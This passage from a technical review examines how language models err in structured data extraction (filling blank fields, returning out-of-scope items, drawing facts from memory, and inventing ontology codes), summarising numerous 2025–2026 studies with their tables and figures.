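| Qwen 32B, one prompt | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, after asking which fields are present | 0.024 | 0.149 |
| Rule-based program, storage volume only | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Llama 1B fits the claim, but two other systems don't. The rule-based program had perfect recall on storage volume with no false values, while GPT-OSS 20B had very low recall and nearly everything it returned was wrong. Surplus values don't affect recall, so only Llama 1B's low precision reveals them.

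The recall figures are also doubtful. In one part of the study, each model reviewed the values it had extracted and rejected those it judged unsupported. Removing values cannot raise recall against a fixed gold list, yet Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000, so the two figures cannot have used the same gold values. The gold answers are another weakness, since GPT-4o mini produced them and Yoon and colleagues adjusted its instructions after it rejected too many values.

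Precision is a better warning than recall, but it depends on how many blanks there are. Suppose a system gets every real value right and fills 10% of the blanks. With 100 real values and 100 blanks, it adds 10 false values and its precision is 0.91. With 900 blanks it adds 90, and its precision falls to 0.53, although its behaviour is the same. The false-fill rate doesn't have this problem:

false-fill rate = blank fields given a value ÷ all blank fields

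The false-fill rate is 10% on both forms. This rate needs recall or a similar measure alongside it, because a program that returns nothing has a false-fill rate of zero.

Some developers measure quality by the share of fields filled, which rewards false fills. Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) had no gold answers for company sustainability reports, so in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* they compared search settings by how many of 29 questions per report got a usable answer. They acknowledge that this measure cannot distinguish a correct value from a confident hallucination.

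*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's MedGemma 3 on extracting details from the hospital notes of 38 bowel-disease patients. The model returned a value where the gold answer had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. Those 1,063 cases include all combinations of variables and values, not just the blanks, so 1.2% is the minimum false-fill rate. The published figures do not give the number of blanks, but if there were only 100, the rate would be 13%.

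Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) counted the blank fields in *RxScribe Bench*. They ran four commercial models three times on each of 200 images of handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Annotators had marked every field as clear, partly legible, blurred or absent.

| Model | Blank fields filled | Hard-to-read fields attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 75.8% |
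| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 80.1% |

The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields also filled the most blanks, and Somil and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between attempting difficult fields and leaving blank ones empty. Compared with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 left only 198 more legible or partly legible fields empty, but filled 1,483 fewer blanks. Despite this restraint, it had the highest overall accuracy of the four models tested. Four models are too few to establish a general rule.

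### Letting the model leave a field blank

The simplest remedy is to allow null in every field that a document might leave blank, or to add "not stated" to each closed list of options. "Not stated" has to be separate from "no" and "never", because a note that doesn't mention smoking is not evidence that the patient never smoked. Without that distinction, even a careful human would have to enter a wrong value.

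The effect of letting a model decline to answer depends on the model. GPT-5.5 invented nothing once the schema allowed this. The nine open-weight models in Usman's test still invented a reaction 60% to 100% of the time. Usman then enforced the schema on five of them, with "insufficient evidence" and null among the permitted answers. In 200 runs, the models never used either answer in the three fields that described the reaction, but they did so 12 times in a fourth field, about controversy. Usman infers that the models avoid the option where it would leave them without an answer. The high rates in prose suggest a simpler explanation, that these models took thousands of likes as evidence of approval.

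Barali and Paudel had better results with open-weight models. On documents with no true item and an enforced minimum of one, allowing "N/A" cut the share of lists containing false items from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. Their instruction also told the model to use "N/A" when the information was unavailable, and their documents contained nothing as suggestive as a count of likes. "N/A" helped less with a minimum of three or five. Across all documents with fewer true items than the minimum, including those with none, it cut the share of padded lists only from 90.1% to 51.0%, and the two smallest models barely used it.

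Removing the minimum number of items is better than adding an exception to it. If the minimum has to stay, a developer can add a sentence telling the model to list what is available when there are fewer items. Without enforcement, the added sentence reduced the share of filled lists on empty documents to 31.8%. On documents that had some true items but too few, it raised the share of true items the models missed from 17.0% to 24.3%.

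Telling a model not to invent values may not be enough when a strict schema requires them. Usman told six models not to infer the reaction. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invented reactions in prose answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, though Phi-4 stopped inventing reactions entirely. Each model was run only ten times.

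Automatic retries can undo a correct blank. Many software libraries send a rejected record back to the model with the validator's error message. Barali and Paudel did this for lists shorter than the required minimum, and the message repeated a requirement that the document could not meet. The share of these lists with too many items rose from 10% before the retry to 69% after it for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3.

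### Deciding first whether a field applies

A system can also decide whether a field applies before it asks for a value. Neuse and colleagues did this with fixed rules. Their system first extracted basic facts, then asked for details of a cancer only if the first round had found one. This prevents a whole group of false fills, but if the first round misses a cancer, the system misses all its details too. They did not measure the effect of the rules separately.

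Yoon and colleagues had the model decide which fields to fill. It first answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each field, and a second prompt requested values only for those marked "yes" or "maybe". F1 fell from 0.767 to 0.048 for Qwen 32B and from 0.702 to 0.051 for Llama 70B. For Qwen 32B, recall was 0.994 and precision 0.025, which suggests that the model marked almost every field "yes" or "maybe" and then supplied values for them. These results count against the remedy as built, but a drop that large in models that did well with a single prompt could also come from a fault in the prompts or the software, and Yoon and colleagues do not rule that out.

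The clearest measurement of such a decision comes from *The MODA General Attribute Suite* (Mitra, 2026), which tested an image model that describes garments in fashion photographs. The model fills in up to 15 fields, such as neckline, closure and material. A separate component estimates whether each field applies, and the system returns a value only if the estimate is high enough. Mitra ran the system on 4,688 garments with and without this component, and scored the output in two ways.

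| Component | Micro-F1, all fields | Micro-F1, annotated fields only |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Off, every field filled | 0.27 | 0.70 |

Switching the component off greatly lowers the score over all fields but slightly raises the score over annotated fields alone. For example, a hypothetical garment might have 15 fields, five of them annotated. With the component off, the system fills all 15 fields and gets four of the five annotated ones right. Over all fields, precision is 4/15, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.40. Over the annotated fields alone, F1 is 0.80. With the component on, the system fills five fields, of which four are annotated and three are right. F1 is then 0.60 over all fields and 0.67 over the annotated ones. The first score counts every value in an unannotated field as false. The second ignores those fields, so leaving them blank doesn't raise it, while leaving an annotated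 field blank can lose a correct answer.

Both scores are calculated correctly, but neither shows whether the component makes good decisions, because the gold data do not record when an attribute is absent. Annotators filled only 33% of the fields, and an empty collar field can mean that the garment has no collar or that nobody described it. Every garment is made of some material, but annotators recorded it for only 3% of garments, so nearly all of the blanks in that field are missing annotations. A system that leaves material out scores well because it matches the annotators' habit of omitting it. Mitra acknowledges that these data cannot distinguish copying such a habit from making a correct decision.

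Another part of the benchmark uses full-body photographs, and its gold data include an explicit "not applicable" label, which makes it possible to score how well a system decides whether a field applies. Mitra's system reached an F1 of 0.66 on this decision, compared with 0.61 for an existing fashion model.

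## Items the text mentions but the task did not ask for

An out-of-scope item does have evidence in the document, unlike a value invented for a blank field, but the evidence concerns the wrong person, event or time. In clinical notes it often concerns a symptom the patient doesn't have. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical language tasks, includes one in which a model finds each medical problem in a hospital discharge summary and gives it one of six statuses. These hypothetical notes all contain the same word:

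| Status | Note |
|---|---|
| Present | Wheezing in both lungs today |
| Absent | No wheezing |
| Possible | May have been wheezing overnight |
| Conditional | Wheezing only when she runs |
| Hypothetical | Return if wheezing starts |
| Someone else's | Brother has wheezing |

If the task is to list the patient's current symptoms, "wheezing" is right for the first note and wrong for at least four of the others. Whether it is right for the runner depends on how the task defines "current".

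The wording of a note can make the status hard to determine. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* gives the example of a patient who denies a family history of heart disease but mentions a grandfather's heart attack. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* traces many extraction errors on Japanese primary care notes to phrases like "Diarrhea, nausea negative", where "negative" may apply to both symptoms or only the second. Human experts would also struggle to agree on these cases.

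Texts often mention items that the task did not ask for. *ClinicalBench* (2026) found that 15.7% of 3,943 links to clinical facts in the records of 43 patients had a status other than "present". A program that treats every mention as a current condition gets all of these wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 84.3%.

Some tasks ask only for items with a particular cause. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find the side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug, in the records of 442 patients. Precision was about 0.41 at each of three institutions, while recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.92. The team reviewed 261 notes that had led to false positives. In 186 (71%), the patient did have the problem, but the note gave another cause or none. In another 44, the problem was only possible or hypothetical, or belonged to someone else.

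These errors add up in long records. At one of the hospitals, patients had 264 notes each on average. If a model wrongly reports a rash in 1% of notes, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one false rash for 93% of patients with that many notes. For that hospital, Bejan and colleagues therefore counted a side effect only if several notes indicated it. The best threshold for GPT-4o was 18 notes.

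### Background mentions in threat reports

The most detailed breakdown of out-of-scope errors comes from computer security. A threat report describes an attack campaign, often alongside earlier campaigns and other groups' methods. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested whether models could extract three types of item from such reports: the groups behind an attack, the identifiers of the software vulnerabilities involved, and the attack techniques. The gold list contains only each campaign's primary entities. The collection covers 354 campaigns and 315 reports. Qian ran two low-cost models on all the reports and used OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison.

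The models found most of these entities, along with a great deal else. Over the whole collection, recall was between 0.81 and 0.99, while micro precision was between 0.03 and 0.34. These are the results for the 93 reports in the test set:

| Model | Item type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Groups | 0.336 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 0.062 | 0.855 |
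| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Techniques | 0.297 | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Groups | 0.284 | 0.978 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 0.069 | 0.884 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Techniques | 0.174 | 0.806 |

GLM returned an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, about one of which was in the gold list. Using a more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did not help. Its precision on vulnerabilities was 0.057 and its recall was 0.899, while its macro F1 on groups was 0.684, against 0.675 for DeepSeek.

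To find out what the surplus items were, Qian sampled 360 returned items, 60 for each combination of low-cost model and item type. Annotators answered three questions about each one:

1. Does the report mention the item?
2. Is the item relevant to this campaign, as opposed to background or related work?
3. Is the relation between the item and the campaign right?

A report on one group's attack might mention that a rival group exploited a different vulnerability two years earlier. That vulnerability passes the first question but fails the second. A group that the report discusses as a suspect in this attack and then clears could pass the second question but fail the third.

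The sample included every item the text did not support but only some of the others, so Qian weighted each item by the number of returned items it represented. Unsupported items made up 10.3% of the sample but 1.2% of the weighted total.

| Finding | Items in sample | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 134 | 65.6% |
| Relevant, but not in the gold list | 120 | 19.9% |
| In the gold list, relevant and correctly related | 52 | 10.0% |
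| In the gold list, but judged irrelevant | 11 | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 37 | 1.2% |
| Unresolved | 5 | 0.4% |
| Relevant, but wrongly related | 1 | 0.2% |

Qian presents the first two shares and the 1.2% as parts of the false positives, but the column adds up to 100% only if it includes the 12.7% of items that match the gold list. When those matches are excluded, background mentions make up about 75% of the false positives, relevant items missing from the gold list 23%, and unsupported items 1.4%.

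A text search can largely confirm that the models rarely invented anything, so that finding is more secure than the division between background and relevant items. For vulnerabilities, at least 99.7% of each model's false positives appeared in the report. The search was lenient, so the 1.2% is a minimum. Two language models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, judged which items were background and which were relevant, and a third settled 36 disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.79 on relevance without the borderline items and 0.68 with them. But both could have misread a report in the same way, and no person had checked their labels. They also judged about a fifth of the gold matches irrelevant to the campaign, so either they or the gold list must have been wrong about those matches.

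The very low precision is partly due to the scoring, which counts every returned mention against a gold list of primary entities. An earlier audit of the same collection matched only primary entities and measured a precision of 0.67 to 0.72 for vulnerabilities. But the models did confuse background with the target. When Qian inserted a sentence about a fake vulnerability and marked it as unrelated to the case, DeepSeek still linked it to the campaign in 26.7% of tests, and GLM in 4.5%. In 30 newer reports, from 2022 to 2025, background mentions were again the largest group of false positives, at 51.2%.

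### Whether a larger model helps

Model size made a large difference in a study of hospital notes. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tested open-weight models on the records of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. Human reviewers made the gold list by checking the charts for each patient's other conditions. Medical researchers use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision. The last column below is estimated from the other two, which are averages over conditions.

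| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False entries per 100 real conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 146 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 41 |
| phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 24 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama made less than a third as many false entries as the 3-billion one and found almost as many real conditions. These figures count out-of-scope and invented conditions together, and all three models are now old.

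The difference in size was extreme, which may be why it mattered more than in Qian's study. The tasks also differed. A better reader can usually work out from the notes whether a patient has diabetes, but can't tell that a gold list contains only the primary vulnerabilities unless that is in the prompt.

Narrow questions give a model less opportunity to return unrequested items. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit to extract the study population, the study design and one result from each of 30 medical articles. Only 3 of the 180 answers included information from the article that the prompt had not requested. The researchers had already revised the prompts four times using sample articles. All 30 articles contained the requested data, so the study did not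 test how the tools respond when a value is missing.

### When the gold list is at fault

A correct item also counts as a false positive if the annotators overlooked it. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had GPT-5.2 decide which of 17 categories of symptoms and signs were present in each of 100 notes. They reread its 83 apparent false positives, of which 45 were probably correct. In the other 38, the model had ignored a negation such as "No ataxia" (16 cases), drawn a weak inference (12), reported a past problem as current (6) or inferred a symptom from a drug (4).

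Others who reread false positives found a smaller share of correct ones:

| Study | False positives reviewed | Correct after all |
|---|---|---|
| Bejan and colleagues | 261 | 22 (8%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 104 | 18 (17%) |
| Hier and colleagues | 83 | 45 (54%) |

GPT-5.2 made 345 positive assignments in all, so its precision was 76%. Counting the 45 as correct would raise it to 89%. Hier and colleagues left the official scores unchanged, and the higher figure may be too generous because the reviewers could see the evidence the model gave for each answer.

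The older models that Bejan and colleagues tested may have made more real errors, which would lower the share of correct items. Annotation quality also varies. In *Kastor* (2025), more than half of one relation extractor's false positives could count as discoveries missing from the gold data. In radiation oncology, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the values in a routine reference database did not match a manual review.

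The studies sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Hier and colleagues counted it as an error to infer spasticity from a prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant, while the Portuguese study counted it as an error not to infer diabetes from regular use of metformin. Either rule can be reasonable, but the model can't determine which one applies unless the instructions specify whether taking a drug is sufficient evidence of a condition.

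An incomplete gold list can also make a worse method look better. Suppose a model returns ten true relations and the gold list contains only six of them, so measured precision is 60%. If a second step deletes the other four, measured precision rises to 100% even though the output has lost four correct facts.

Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, showed that this happens in practice. Sun scored the same GPT-5.2 answers against DocRED, a collection of documents with annotated relations, and against Re-DocRED, a revision that adds 22,754 relations to the 998 documents used. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own answer. In the rule-based method, a program checks the answer against logical rules, such as "if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse", and the model uses the list of violations to revise it.

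| Method | F1 on DocRED | F1 on Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Self-Refine | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Rule-based feedback | 0.294 | 0.296 |

Of eight methods, Self-Refine ranked first on DocRED and fifth on Re-DocRED, while rule-based feedback moved from fifth to first. Of the relations that Self-Refine deleted, 14% were true according to DocRED and 31% according to Re-DocRED. The rule-based method ranked lower on DocRED because DocRED often lists a relation in only one direction, so the reverse relations that the method added counted as false.

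Training on an incomplete list can teach a model to omit correct items. Sun trained a smaller model with a reward based partly on its DocRED score. This raised the model's F1 by 0.025 on DocRED but lowered it by 0.005 on Re-DocRED. About 20% of the predictions the model stopped making were true relations missing from DocRED.

Sun suggests testing a gold list before using it, by counting the missing relations that rules can infer from its entries. The count was 1.71 per 100 gold relations for DocRED and 0.26 for Re-DocRED. A low count doesn't prove that a list is complete, because the rules can infer only 6.8% of the relations added in Re-DocRED.

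### Questions with more than one right answer

Two answers can also differ without either being wrong. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's answers with people's published answers to 17 questions about each of 187 papers on AI in medical education. The answers differed in 769 of 3,179 cases (24.2%).

| Reason for disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
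| Both answers were justifiable | 330 |
| An answer lacked detail or was slightly misclassified | 253 |
| Only the person was inaccurate | 138 |
| Only the model was inaccurate | 47 |
| Both were inaccurate | 1 |

Scoring the model against the human answers would have counted 769 errors, but the model was inaccurate in only 48 cases, or 1.51% of all answers, compared with 4.37% for people. The model never claimed that a paper contained something it did not. Some of the human errors were out-of-scope items, as when a reviewer mistook an author's affiliation for the country where the study took place.

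The comparison is probably biased in the model's favour, because Long and colleagues revised the prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and they used GPT-5-mini, from the same developer as the model being tested, to check the answers for errors. They have also filed a patent application for the extraction method. Their evidence that some questions are open to interpretation is stronger. On a subset of 30 papers and five questions, two sets of human answers agreed with each other no better than the model agreed with people.

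They suggest telling a badly worded question from an open one by running it several times, adding definitions or examples, and running it again. If the answers vary less, the wording was the problem. If they still vary, the question probably has several defensible answers, and the schema should allow for that. Across the 17 questions, agreement between repeated runs correlated at 0.85 with agreement between the model and people. But consistent answers can still be wrong, so the method finds unclear questions more reliably than errors.

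### Narrower instructions and counterexamples

Qian told the models to return only primary entities, to match the gold list. On 90 reports, macro F1 for groups rose from 0.679 to 0.789 for DeepSeek and from 0.637 to 0.803 for GLM. For vulnerabilities, it rose only from about 0.22 to 0.234 for both models. The difference could be because a report may name the attackers prominently but list a dozen vulnerabilities without making clear which ones mattered.

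A limit of three items per type raised DeepSeek's micro precision on vulnerabilities from 0.060 to 0.381, but macro F1 rose only from 0.219 to 0.226. The limit removed many wrong items from the longest lists without helping the model choose the right ones.

Stating a condition explicitly does not ensure that a model applies it. Bejan and colleagues asked the model whether the patient had experienced each problem "because of exposure to" the cancer drugs, but most false positives still had another cause or none. Longer descriptions of each side effect improved results in a pilot with 30 patients, but these mainly added synonyms, which help a model recognize a problem rather than its cause. Hier and colleagues measured the same precision, 0.612, with long and short annotation rules, though on only ten notes.

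Counterexamples show a model what falls outside a category. *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) added 15 to every training example, each asking for a type of event absent from the text, so the correct output was empty. Written guidelines for each event type improved results on both datasets when training did not include these counterexamples. When it did, the effect of the guidelines varied, with a further gain on one dataset, RichERE. Guidelines and counterexamples may partly teach the same distinctions.

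Counterexamples can also improve the guidelines. In *EAGER* (2026), a language model receives ten annotated examples of an event type and 15 texts that contain only other types. It then writes a definition of the event, a description of each role and notes on borderline cases, all of which go into the schema as comments. Given only positive examples of "attack", a model might write a definition broad enough to include threats.

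Another option is to extract every mention with its status and let a program discard the unwanted ones. *ClinicalBench* assigns statuses with 122 phrase patterns, such as "family history of" and "risk of". This raised scores by an average of 16.1 percentage points on questions that depend on negation, conditions, uncertainty or family history. The patterns recognized negation well, with an F1 of 0.97, but the test included only ten family history mentions and four hypothetical ones. A developer can also keep the discarded mentions and check them later, which is impossible if the model leaves them out.

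## Items drawn from the model's own knowledge: general terms, outside facts and invented codes

A model can also add items from what it learned in training. Suppose a referral letter says that the Mayo Clinic treated a patient for a heart attack, and a model makes three errors when it fills in a record from the letter. It lists "cardiovascular disease" instead of "heart attack". It gives the hospital's city as Rochester, Minnesota, which the letter does not mention. It also adds a diagnosis code that does not exist.

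Each error needs a different check. To catch the general term, a reviewer has to notice that the letter supports a more specific one. An encyclopedia can't confirm that the patient went to Rochester, because the clinic has its main campus there but also has hospitals in Arizona and Florida. The code is the only one of the three that a program can check without the letter, by looking it up in the official list.

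### General terms

A model that is unsure which heart condition a note describes is less likely to be wrong if it names the broader group.

Tests of whether a text supports an item can reward models for drawing items from their own knowledge. *GraphMERT* (2025) compares how well several models turn diabetes research into triples of head, relation and tail. Two language models judged whether the source passage supported each triple and, separately, whether the triple was valid, meaning that its relation made sense between that head and tail.

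| Measure | Judge | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passage | Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 40.2% |
| Supported by the passage | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.4% | 49.1% |
| Valid | Qwen3-32B | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| Valid | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 66.0% |

The smaller model scored higher on support but lower on validity. *GraphMERT* attributes this to short, generic tails such as "disease" and "complication", which a judge can accept as compatible with almost any medical passage. This explanation is based on reading examples, not on counting generic terms.

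The instructions also affect how general the items are. Carta, Piano and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Zero-Shot LLM Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction*, had GPT-3.5 extract entities from tourist web pages about Cagliari, in Sardinia. The model returned 27 entities from one page when the prompt defined "entity" and 62 when it didn't. Most of the extra entities were general, such as "Sea view" and "Shopping streets", and the descriptions were also vaguer without the definition. One page is not enough to establish the size of the effect, but a definition is easy to add.

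General terms can cause further errors. Human assessors rejected "Nature" as an entity on a page about a park, because it was too abstract and the page barely discussed it. They then had to reject the triple that listed "Nature" as part of the park.

### When a general term is the right answer

A general term is correct if the document supports nothing more specific, as when a note mentions only "heart disease". It is also correct if the task is to identify topics or categories. Keyphrase generation, for example, includes absent keyphrases, which do not appear in the document, as well as present ones. "Machine learning" could be a good keyphrase for a paper that discusses decision trees and neural networks but never uses the broader term, because someone searching for papers on machine learning would want to find it.

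Absent keyphrases, which do not appear in the document, are hard to score. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (2025) finds that the best published F1 for them barely reaches 11% on a standard benchmark. It suggests that this is partly because outputs must strictly match a single reference list, even though such phrases can be worded in many ways.

Other tasks have good reasons to exclude phrases that do not occur in the text. In *ConExion*, Norouzi, Hertling and Sack (2025) had their program delete such phrases so that they could trace every concept to a place in the text. They acknowledge that this also removes accurate concepts that the model worded differently from the text.

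They also varied the word for what the model should extract. On abstracts averaging 5.55 gold phrases, Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 0.41 when asked for "keyphrases" and 0.20 when asked for "topics". It may have described the topics in its own words, and the program then deleted those answers. But "topics" was the best of five words for the smaller Llama 3 8B, with an F1 of 0.39, so developers have to test the wording on the model they use.

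Relations can also be too general or too specific. One of the Cagliari pages describes the Bastione di Santa Croce as a panoramic terrace in the city. Carta and colleagues preferred the relation "has landmark" to "includes", which they considered too generic, and to "has panoramic terrace", which few other triples could reuse. "Has panoramic terrace" is closer to the text, but "has landmark" makes it easier to search for all of a city's landmarks.

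### Facts the document does not contain

Reading requires some outside knowledge. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) gives the example of "Idaho businesswoman", which a reader can interpret only if they know that Idaho is a place. Even carefully made gold lists depend on such knowledge. Adding the woman's date of birth from memory would be different, because no words in the document express it.

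An early measure of such additions comes from Carta and colleagues. Their assessors marked which correct items went beyond the text, and calculated

σ = correct items drawn from the model's own knowledge ÷ all correct items

The result was 9.20% for entity descriptions and 0% for relations. In one case, the page mentioned only "WWII" and GPT-3.5 added that it was a global war that lasted from 1939 to 1945. The prompt had asked for descriptions, which makes this kind of addition more likely. The measure counts only correct items, so it leaves out anything the model remembered wrongly.

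More recent evidence shows large differences between models. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about people who share names with 995 public figures. One begins "Sheryl Crow likes long walks" and adds only that she keeps a vegetable garden. Three models were asked to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone. The texts gave none of these, so the right answer was always "cannot determine", which the instructions allowed. The models also received each text with an ordinary name in place of the famous one, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

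Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in a remembered occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never did so for the unrelated names. Of the 359 labels it gave the famous names in these fields, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person. The text supported none of them, but checking them against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors.

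No model returned the famous person's details when the text contradicted them by describing the namesake as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. A developer who tests a model only with such texts would therefore miss the problem.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, a single added sentence could make the problem much worse or remove it. These figures show how much more often it filled in remembered facts for famous names than for unrelated ones, in percentage points:

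| Added sentence or change | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Inaccurate annotators will be removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for every specific label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder that the person is only a namesake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name replaced with "[PERSON]" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threat to remove inaccurate annotators increased the number of unsupported labels, even though it reads like a request for care. Wang and Song's explanation is that if a model treats quality as factual accuracy, using memorized facts makes sense, because its memorized facts about famous people are nearly always true.

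The two remedies had different side effects. The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% when the text stated it. Hiding the name raised that accuracy to 100%, because the pronouns remained. But hiding names is less practical when they are among the items to extract, and it can remove evidence, such as the hospital's location in "University Hospital Zurich".

The 17% rate applies to short texts about very famous people, and it should be far lower for patients who aren't publicly known. Even among the public figures, the rate was 30.7% for those who received steady attention on Wikipedia and 7.3% for those whose attention spiked in a single month. A database built this way would contain more information about well-known people than the documents support.

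Outside knowledge may affect relations more than names. In a vendor test of only eight documents, Scidonia's *Ghost Entities* reports that 11.5% of GPT-5.4's relations had no support in the phrase the model cited, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many of GPT-5.4's unsupported relations correctly linked a paper to its author. But the test checked only the cited phrase, and some of the flagged entities appeared elsewhere in the document, so these rates count wrong citations as well as outside facts.

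*GraphMERT* offers a rougher estimate. Its judges assessed the triples under a stricter rule, which accepted only what the passage supported, and a looser one, which also accepted general truths. For Qwen3-32B's triples, the looser rule raised the accepted share from 40.2% to 48.1% with one judge but lowered it from 49.1% to 44.3% with the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share probably fell because Gemini gave no verdict on 25.4% of the triples under the looser rule, up from 9.2% under the stricter one. Among the triples Gemini did judge, acceptance rose from 54% to 59%. Between 5% and 8% of the triples may therefore have been true in general but unsupported by their passage.

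A model's report of where its answer came from may describe how the answer arose, but it does not show whether the current document supports it. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gave four open-weight models a text saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, and they answered "Tokyo". The study then removed or replaced that sentence and asked for the source of the answer. No model changed the source it reported, which is reasonable because the answer had come from the document. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, adding a sentence that named Paris also did not change the source it reported.

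Memory seems to matter less when the task is only to find and label names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) replaced labels such as "location" with arbitrary symbols and concluded that models were not relying on memorized pairs of names and labels. This does not rule out the problem that Wang and Song found, because the experiment did not test requests for facts missing from the text.

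### Why models compose codes

Supplying a code nearly always requires knowledge from outside the text. A clinical note may mention ataxia, but it rarely includes HP:0001251, the identifier for ataxia in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of symptoms and signs. The digits cannot be worked out from the meaning of "ataxia", but a model that has not learned the identifier can still write a string that looks like one.

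In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the identifiers of 18,988 terms from this list and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of cells. The prompt requested only the identifier and did not offer a way to decline.

| Measure | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
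| Correct, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Terms never used to annotate a disease or protein | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Correct among those unused terms | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The strongest predictor of success was exposure to the identifier, measured by how often it appeared in research papers and how often curators had used the term. The length of the term and its place in the hierarchy mattered little. Even if the unused terms were excluded, accuracy on the phenotype list would have been only about 15%.

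Training a model on medical data does not necessarily stop it from inventing codes. *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic cases, tried using Google's medical model MedGemma to find identifiers in UMLS, a system that connects many medical vocabularies. MedGemma confidently returned identifiers that did not exist, and the developers dropped it from that step.

### The SNOMED CT study

SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary of clinical terms in which each concept has a numerical code. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested how often Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 invent such codes. They used a collection of 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of which form the test set, and counted a code as invented if it was not in the March 2025 US edition. There were four settings:

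- In the end-to-end setting, the model finds each medical term, gives its exact character positions and assigns a code.
- In the mention setting, the model copies each term, notes which occurrence it is and assigns a code. A program then works out the position.
- In the correct-span setting, the model receives the annotated terms and their positions and only assigns codes.
- In the retrieval setting, the model extracts the terms, a program finds the five SNOMED CT names closest in meaning to each, and the model chooses one.

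The ranges below cover the three models. Character overlap is an average over concepts. For each concept, it is the number of characters assigned to it in both the model's output and the gold list, divided by the number assigned to it in either.

| Setting | Invented, all codes | Invented, distinct codes | F1 | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 2–16% | 0.2–2.2% |
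| Mention | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 44–61% | 4.8–9.0% |
| Correct spans | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | Not reported | 6.7–12.4% |
| Retrieval | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 19–23% | 11.7–14.6% |

Invented codes make up a larger share of distinct codes than of all codes returned, because real codes recur more often. If a model returns 30 real codes a total of 85 times and 15 invented codes once each, 15% of all the codes it returns are invented, but 33% of the distinct ones are.

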